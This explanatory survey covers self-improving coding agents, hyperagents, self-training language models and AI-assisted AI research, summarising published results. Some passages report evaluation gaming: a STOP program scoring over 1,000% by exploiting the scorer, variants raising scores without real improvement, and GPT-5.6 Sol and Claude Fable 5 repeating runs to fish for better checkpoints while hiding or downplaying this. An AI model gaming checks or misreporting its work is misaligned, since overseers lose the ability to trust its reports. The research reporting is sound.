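### A good agent can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also make better edits to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to which agent to edit next.

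Their alternative measure covers an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The machine's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the score it can expect its clade to reach:

CMP(a) = E[the highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends]

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. The system cannot calculate this in advance, so it uses the tests so far:

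estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solved 3 of 10 each. Agent B solved 4 of 10, but its two children solved 6 and 7. The Darwin machine would favour A over B as a parent. The Huxley machine pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives estimates of 12/30 = 40% for A and 17/30 = 57% for B, so it favours B. The estimate is an average, whereas the definition concerns the best agent in the clade. The system gives stronger agents more tests so that they count for more in the average, which brings the estimate closer to the definition.

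The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time, and can stop testing a weak agent early. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. To pick a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on the successes and failures of that agent's clade, and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for a clade with few tests, so new lines have a chance of being picked.

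Wang and colleagues ran both machines from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each:

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The scores differ by only about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The saving in computing time is much clearer, though part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel. The clade estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.778 and 0.626, after the researchers excluded the tests that would have made the comparison circular. These figures come from the Huxley machine's own searches, so the two measures were not tested on the same set of agents.

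In a longer run with GPT-5 mini, the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.2% to 61.4% over 8,000 tests. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs takes no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made the original design difficult, and the working system can only estimate CMP.

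Not every edit does what its name suggests. One agent from the searches has a function for resolving errors automatically, but it only records messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module".

### Comparing attempts before editing

The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on one failed task, so it can be hard to tell a general weakness from a problem specific to that task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's search but gives the agent more evidence before each edit. Sometimes the agent sees two of its own attempts at different tasks, so that it can look for a recurring weakness. At other times it sees how an agent from another line of descent approached a task it also attempted. It then writes its own version of whatever the other agent did better, instead of copying the code.

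The system takes these records from the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests. It also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, so different lines are more likely to have attempted the same tasks.

Comparing failed tasks might help locate a fault in the scaffold. If the agent fails a task that needs four parts of the scaffold, any of the four could be faulty. If it also fails a task that needs only one of those four parts, and a single fault caused both failures, the fault must be in the shared part. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of this kind, comparisons make a correct repair more likely. But the proof assumes that the comparison is informative, which it may not be, because two failures can have separate causes.

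With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and 200 tests per search, the results were:

| | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot, 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Mendel, without comparing tasks | | 79.7% |
| Mendel, without comparing lines of descent | | 74.6% |

The version that could compare tasks but not lines scored below the Huxley machine. Either comparing tasks does not help by itself, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of runs.

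The Mendel machine's improvements also carried over better to other benchmarks. Its Polyglot agent scored 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger projects, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley machine's agent.

### Choosing edits without benchmark tests

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark tasks from the search altogether. In their method, called ELITE, a language model decides which edits to keep by reading the code:

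1. The system examines the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Automatic checks discard copies that do not run or that break set rules, such as which files an edit may change.
4. The language model compares the remaining copies, works out which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes one new agent that combines compatible changes.
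5. If the new agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the current agent stays.

In one generation, for example, the combined agent could report that a command had failed and could read long outputs without timing out. Each of the two copies it was made from could do only one of these.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, which guided their searches with tasks from SWE-bench Pro. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks. The scores below are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

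| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests in search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The machines that tested their agents gained more than 26 points on the benchmark they used and almost nothing on the others. In another experiment, the system tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each generation and kept the best instead of combining them. This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 91.7%, but the Polyglot score was 62.0%, below the starting agent's. This was a single run, but it suggests that choosing copies by test score favours edits that suit the test. The agent that the original Darwin Gödel Machine developed on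 SWE-bench did transfer to Polyglot, so the problem does not always arise.

The automatic checks are essential to ELITE. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly worse than before the search. But the checks test only whether an agent works, not whether it is better. In a run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, five of the ten generations changed the agent, and its score fell twice. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added five points. Most of the improvement therefore came from one round of edits by the starting agent, before the system could benefit from having improved itself.

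ELITE also improved results with a much stronger language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a different starting scaffold, an established agent called mini-swe-agent. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%.

### The limits of editing the scaffold

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. A better scaffold can give the model better tools, more attempts and a record of what it has already tried, but the frozen model still writes every edit and, in ELITE, also judges them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but left this out because of the computation it would need.

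Freezing the model makes improvements easy to reuse. Liu and colleagues took the scaffold developed on Polyglot with the small Qwen model and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The combination solved 96.9% of the full benchmark.

The Darwin machine also depends on its test measuring the same kind of work as editing its own code. An agent that gets better at fixing software may also get better at fixing itself, because it is software. The Huxley machine's results show that the link between these two skills is weak even for coding agents. If an agent's task were creative writing, a higher score would give little reason to expect better edits to its code.

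The search procedure is also fixed. Agents cannot edit the archive's rules, the formula for picking parents or the choice of benchmark, though Sakana AI reports that some variants still raised their scores without getting better at the task. People also wrote the instructions that o1 follows to turn a failure into an edit request. An agent can therefore improve how it carries out a request, but not how the system decides what to request. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*.

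## Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The paper points out that an improver that never changes may still produce better and better agents. Hyperagents are programs that can edit a large part of their own improver. Two earlier systems, STOP and Gödel Agent, tried this with language models.

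### A program that improves programs, applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that improves other programs. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores code, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. This improver is itself a piece of code, so the researchers could run it on itself. To do that they needed a way to score improvers, and they used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces:

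û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, L is the language model, and I(u, s, L) is the solution that the improver I returns. Each improver then produces the next one:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Suppose the current improver scores 50%, 60% and 70% on three tasks, an average of 60%. When it is run on its own code, it generates several rewritten versions of itself, tests each on the three tasks and returns the best, which averages 66%. That version does the rewriting in the next round.

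The improver includes the code that searches for and selects solutions, so a rewrite can change that code. GPT-4 wrote some improvers that kept several promising versions and extended each, and others that sometimes accepted a worse version to escape a dead end.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but a few labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first rounds of self-improvement. It fell with GPT-3.5, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced random pieces of text in the code they were given. Short puzzle solutions often still worked after these changes, but the improver's longer code did not.

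Zelikman and colleagues doubted that the method would work consistently with any open model of the time. Relying on an open model is no longer a barrier, because the Mendel Gödel Machine improved its scaffold with a fairly small open-weight model.

They also took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five new tasks:

| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
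| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is early evidence that a system can get better at improving programs in general. But û measures how well an improver improves task solutions, and the improver with the highest û may not be the best at rewriting improvers. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can damage every later round.

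### Rewriting a running program

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe an agent that can rewrite both its method for solving tasks, π, and its method for improving, I:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

Here r is the latest score and g is the goal. The agent makes these changes in memory while it runs. Python finds a function by its name, so a program can attach new code to an existing name, a technique called monkey patching. Gödel Agent's main function calls itself at the end of each round, so the next round uses the new code, whereas a loop already in progress would keep running the old code.

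With GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent solved 64.2% of mathematics problems written in several languages. The same model solved 28.0% when prompted to reason step by step, and Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed meta agent designs other agents, solved 53.4%. On three other benchmarks, Gödel Agent led Meta Agent Search by at most 1.5 points. A version of Gödel Agent without restrictions solved 90.6% of the mathematics problems, mainly because it used stronger models such as GPT-4o.

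Editing a running program is risky. Of 100 attempts on the mathematics problems, 92 had a temporary drop in score, 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with, and 4 stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

Gödel Agent did edit that code in ways that look useful, such as adding more detailed error reports. But the experiments compare task scores, so they don't show whether these edits made later edits better. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) raises a related objection to STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine: a higher final score doesn't show that any particular edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

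### A task agent and a meta agent in one program

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable Python program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code.

The task agent and the meta agent both start very simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer. The meta agent gives a language model a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The program also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the starting prompt mentions neither. Unlike an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the meta agent therefore decides itself what to change.

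The search works much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an archive of earlier versions. If an edit changes a copy's meta agent, the new meta agent makes the edits when that copy becomes a parent.

| What a hyperagent can edit | What stays fixed in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| The prompts of both agents | The language models |
| The tools, and the code that reads the model's answers | The tasks and their data |
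| Memory, logs and error handling | The program that scores agents |
| The order of steps, and the number of model calls and retries | The rule for picking parents, the number of rounds and the time limit for each |

### Reviewing papers and training robots

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 rounds, on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a function that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

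The table gives median test scores with 95% confidence intervals. Because there were only five runs, each interval extends from the lowest result to the highest.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
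| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing would score about 0.5, since one agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time. An agent also had to pass a short preliminary test on both tasks before it was fully tested on either, which made the first steps harder.

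Even so, editing the meta agent clearly helped. On both tasks, the worst hyperagent run beat the best run that kept the original meta agent, although the margin on the robot task was only 0.007. In paper review, much of the difference may come from whether the system corrected the format at all.

Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant, so they did about as well without needing people to adapt the procedure to these tasks. They found a better kind of solution to the robot task. Their reward functions almost always taught the robot to jump, while rewarding height directly makes it stand as tall as it can. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to that of the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

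### Testing the meta agent on a new task

To measure the ability to improve separately from the ability to do tasks, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new agents:

imp@k = score of the best new agent − score of A

If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.65, imp@50 is the difference, 0.45. M makes every edit and doesn't change during the test, so the result reflects how well M can already improve agents. The researchers pick the best agent using one set of problems and report its score on another.

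The new task was grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, with human experts' grades as the standard. From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, the researchers took the agent whose descendants had improved on it most. They gave less weight to gains in later generations, so a grandchild's gain of 0.2 counted as 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072. They then undid the edits to one of the agent's two parts to find out which part produced any benefit.

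| Part carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 in the five runs, from lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the strongest evidence that a system learned to improve. The meta agents had never worked on mathematics grading, yet all five produced good graders from the original task agent. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing on the same task, with a best result of 0.010.

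The starting score was again zero because of the answer format. One of the agents estimated, in a prompt it wrote, that the two most common grades each apply to about 35% of solutions. If that is right, an agent with no skill at grading could score about 0.35, roughly half of the 0.620 gain, by giving every solution the most common grade.

### What the meta agents had built

The meta agents first learned to look at test results before making an edit. They also added tools that nobody had asked for:

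- A performance tracker records the score of each generation and compares the average of the latest five with that of the five before.
- A persistent memory stores conclusions and plans as well as scores. One entry describes generation 55 as the most accurate at paper review (63%) but too harsh, and generation 64 (61%) as better balanced, and proposes combining the two.
- A bias detector warns when one answer dominates. After it flagged the agent that accepted 99% of papers, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.
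- A planning rule suggests fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain, and only cautious fixes when two or fewer are left.

Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory in particular for success on mathematics grading, but they base this on reading the code and did not test it by removing one tool at a time. *SelfSearch* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its agents edit themselves using records of their earlier self-edits, without using benchmark scores to guide the search. They gained up to 11.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

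An engineer would probably have included most of these tools from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a system can turn a very weak improver into a competent one that also works on a new kind of task. It doesn't show that a competent improver can keep getting better. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets this higher standard by requiring that successive revisions, each inherited from the last, improve later adaptation. One test would be to measure imp@50 for meta agents from rounds 25, 50 and 100 of the same run.

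The closest experiment gave a weak result. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep editing themselves on mathematics grading for 200 rounds. Those that started from the earlier runs reached 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. Agents from the earlier runs had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with the meta agent fixed, so four times as many rounds and continued self-editing added only 0.010.

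The system could still improve on a grader designed by people, raising ProofAutoGrader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Most of the gain came from no longer treating partly correct solutions as entirely right or entirely wrong.

### How close this comes to full self-reference

A hyperagent can rewrite its meta agent, the part that proposes changes, but not the part that judges them. It therefore falls short of full self-reference, which requires rewriting both. Because the judging part stays fixed, a hyperagent that breaks its meta agent ruins only one copy, while the same mistake can end a Gödel Agent's run.

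In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents edit the rule for picking parents. The system began by picking at random, and in each round the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents. Within a few rounds, every run had invented a version of a well-known method called upper confidence bound:

priority = score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of children the agent has, N is the total number of children, and c sets how much to favour agents with few children. With c = 0.5 and N = 8, an agent that scores 0.6 and has all eight children gets a priority of about 0.85. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 1.14, so the system picks it despite its lower score.

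The average test score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random picking, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. The evolved rules became complicated and sensitive to their settings, and the runs did not reliably find a better rule than the researchers' own.

Even in this experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring program fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. Agents can still game a fixed scoring program. In an early STOP experiment, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%.

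Later systems differ in which parts they keep fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, but checks each new evaluator against correct answers that no evaluator can influence. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the meta agent's prompt and procedure are editable, but a fixed core rejects any edit that noticeably lowers the score on either of two sets of tasks or raises costs by more than half. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the core holds the edit for a person to review. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) keeps the outer loop fixed and rejects any rewritten method that contains an instruction to weaken a check.

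Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scoring never changed. They also compare agents by rounds instead of computation. An evolved agent can make more model calls per round than the original, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

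The language model that writes the edits also stays frozen. *RSIFlow* (2026) allows changes to the task agent's weights, but it too keeps the meta agent's weights fixed.

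## Language models that retrain or redesign networks

An agent that edits only its scaffold still depends on a language model it cannot improve. A language model can go further by writing training data for itself or code for a new network. Researchers have made both work on a small scale. The largest AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, although people still direct that work.

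### A model that writes its own training data

A language model with seven billion weights can't practically write out seven billion new numbers, and it has no way to determine what most of them should be. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write text, which an ordinary training step turns into weight changes. They call the system SEAL and the text a self-edit.

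In their main experiment, the model reads a passage and lists its implications. From a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 and closed in 1990, for example, it might write that the bridge was in use for 58 years. A fixed program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ stands for the weights, SE for the self-edit, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the given text more likely. To save computation, the program trains a small set of extra numbers that it adds to the original weights.

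The model also learns to write better self-edits, by reinforcement learning:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without having the passage in front of it.
4. The program takes the self-edit that helped most and trains the original model to write more like it.

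This needs only a score for each self-edit, so no gradient has to pass through the fine-tuning in step 2. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but found the training unstable.

The program discards the copies after step 3, so during this training the model gets better at writing self-edits but doesn't keep what the copies learned from the passages. It keeps that knowledge only if someone later applies a self-edit permanently.

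### What the self-edits achieved

The researchers tested SEAL with the model Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
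| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points with one passage and 2.8 with 200, and made a small model as good as a much larger one at writing training data. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Some of it may come from longer self-edits, because they became more detailed and asking for longer ones also helped.

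The second task used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids. Here a self-edit specifies whether to create extra training examples by rotating or flipping the grids, how large the training steps should be, and how many times to go through the data. A small Llama model tried five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the 40 attempts led to a correct answer, compared with 8 before it, while the model solved none of the puzzles without weight changes.

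However, the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with good settings, and settings that people had already worked out solved all eight. The test was very small, and SEAL found part of what its designers already knew.

### Forgetting and cost

Self-edits interfere with each other as they accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues gave one model a series of passages and applied a new self-edit after each. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. An edit to one function in a scaffold can leave the other functions unchanged, but a weight update changes numbers that the model also uses for other knowledge. SEAL's reward covers only the current passage, so it doesn't penalize this damage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks.

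Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and would take longer with a larger model, because the program has to fine-tune and test the whole model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 evaluations, which take about four to six hours if they run one after another.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let it learn from any text, but the model would also be writing the test used to score it.

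SEAL can choose its training data and, on the puzzles, some settings of the learning rule, but the rule itself and the reward stay fixed. Later systems such as SIA combine weight updates with scaffold edits.

### Writing a network as code

A language model can also design an architecture by writing the program that defines it. Other software trains the network and measures its performance, and the language model uses the result to write the next version. Unlike DARTS, this method doesn't need mixtures, rounding or a fixed list of operations, but each candidate needs its own training run.

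ASI-Arch, a system from 2025, designed new architectures for language models whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It started from DeltaNet, a network with fast weights, and ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours. Its developers reported 106 new architectures that beat the human-designed ones they used for comparison.

ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments averaged only about 11 GPU-hours each, which was possible because the search used networks with about 20 million weights. Training networks of a more useful size takes far more computation. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for AI research agents, lists a task in which one run trains language models of up to 2.5 billion weights and takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours. That is nearly as many GPU-hours as the entire ASI-Arch search used, and 1,773 such runs would take about 33 million. A search therefore has to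 rely on small networks, even though the design that works best at that size may not work best in larger networks.

The ASI-Arch paper compares its result to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and claims a scaling law for scientific discovery because the number of successful architectures rose steadily with computation. The evidence is much weaker than these claims suggest, because the count would also rise steadily if the search kept finding minor variants that were all slightly better than DeltaNet. Evidence for a scaling law would need to show that the best architecture keeps improving as computation increases, and that the improvement holds in large models.

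*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* applies the same approach to small networks that control other algorithms. Each network adjusts the settings of an optimiser while the optimiser searches for the lowest value of a function. One agent rewrites the code for the network, its training and the optimiser. A second agent rewrites both the first agent's instructions and its own, as in a hyperagent. Both agents use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model whose weights stay fixed.

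The system makes 100 rounds of edits. It trains each candidate for five passes and the final design for 20. On ordinary optimisation problems, a candidate's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

If the optimiser starts at 100, the lowest possible value is 0 and it reaches 20, the score is 0.8. The developers report a "performance leap" of 121.7% over the best existing methods on these problems. The score cannot exceed 1, so a gain that large is possible only if the best existing method scored below about 0.45. The figure may instead mean that the new design scored 1.217 times as much as the best existing method. The developers list the testing procedure among the project's files, but don't make clear whether the agents could change how the system scored their work.

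### A faster way to train the same model

Some changes to training take much less computation to test than a new architecture does. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them. In one project, it searched for a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. Its solution made these multiplications 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%.

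These two figures imply that the calculation took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. But the new code was easy to test, because it had to give the same results as the old code in less time, and checking this did not require training a model. This is also the kind of rewrite that suits a Gödel machine best.

AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train later versions of the models it runs on. But this loop is weak, because faster training produces the same model at a lower cost. AlphaEvolve becomes better at making improvements only if the developers spend the savings on making the model more capable.

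### Keeping the old weights

A network that designs a new architecture usually cannot pass its weights on. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights doesn't fit a layer with 1,500 inputs. Even when the sizes match, the old weights may not suit the new operations, because training adjusted them to work with the old ones. In the two-weight network, replacing the second multiplication with an addition changed the output from 1 to 2.5. Developers therefore usually train a new architecture from random weights, and lose whatever the old network had learned unless they teach it to the new one.

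The main exception is growth. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens showed in *Net2Net* (2015) how to make a network larger without changing its output. The two-weight network computes

y = 2 × (0.5 × x)

To widen it, the method copies the middle unit and splits its outgoing weight between the two copies:

y = 1 × (0.5 × x) + 1 × (0.5 × x)

To deepen it, the method inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged, such as a multiplication by 1. In both cases the larger network starts with everything the smaller one had learned, and training continues from there. Two identical copies would receive identical gradients and never learn different things, so the method adds a little random noise to make them differ.

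Later methods preserve the output less strictly. In *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (2023), Wang, Panda and colleagues trained a rule that calculates starting weights for a large network from those of a small one. This saved up to half the computation needed to train the large network from scratch.

Enlarging a trained network can also preserve its old mistakes. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, for ten months, repeatedly enlarging or changing its network while trying to preserve its behavior. It then trained the final design from scratch in two months, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the original. The new version benefited from having the final settings from the start, but the result shows that keeping old weights isn't always worthwhile.

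These methods work for adding units and layers, but replacing one operation with another generally changes the output, so the network needs at least some retraining. The growth methods also rely on people to decide when and how the network grows.

### Whether a successor counts as self-modification

A model that trains another model does not change itself, because its own weights stay the same. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the final stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. A reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* suggests that the task was small.

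Published definitions mostly agree with this. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an update that a system brings about in its own weights or scaffold. Niu and colleagues count only improvements to the system already in use. They classify it as ordinary training if developers save the system's data and later use it to train a better model.

But this excludes less than it seems to. The Darwin Gödel Machine also leaves each parent unchanged and edits a copy. It seems natural to call this self-modification because the child inherits most of its parent's code and can make the next edit. A network trained from random weights differs from that child in degree. It inherits no weights, but it might learn from text that its predecessor wrote, using training code that its predecessor improved.

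When a language model designs its successor, the larger system of models, training code and the people who run them modifies itself, but the model does not. Whether improvements can compound depends on whether each new model does more of the work of building the next one. Good's 1966 argument about machines that design more capable successors depends only on this condition, not on any machine editing itself.

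### Inventing a training method

A model that builds better successors will eventually need ideas that people have not already supplied. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by the research group Epoch AI, which asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had come across SDPO in training.

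Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The 15% figure compares results after similar amounts of time, since Sol's method made training much slower. A more generous comparison gives 35%. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying known methods.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Their records show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own extra runs at all.

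Newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

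AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests show progress only on narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In two case studies of unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

### Faster progress with people in charge

AI can speed up research considerably without inventing much by itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses interviews and internal data to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

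The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score on the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

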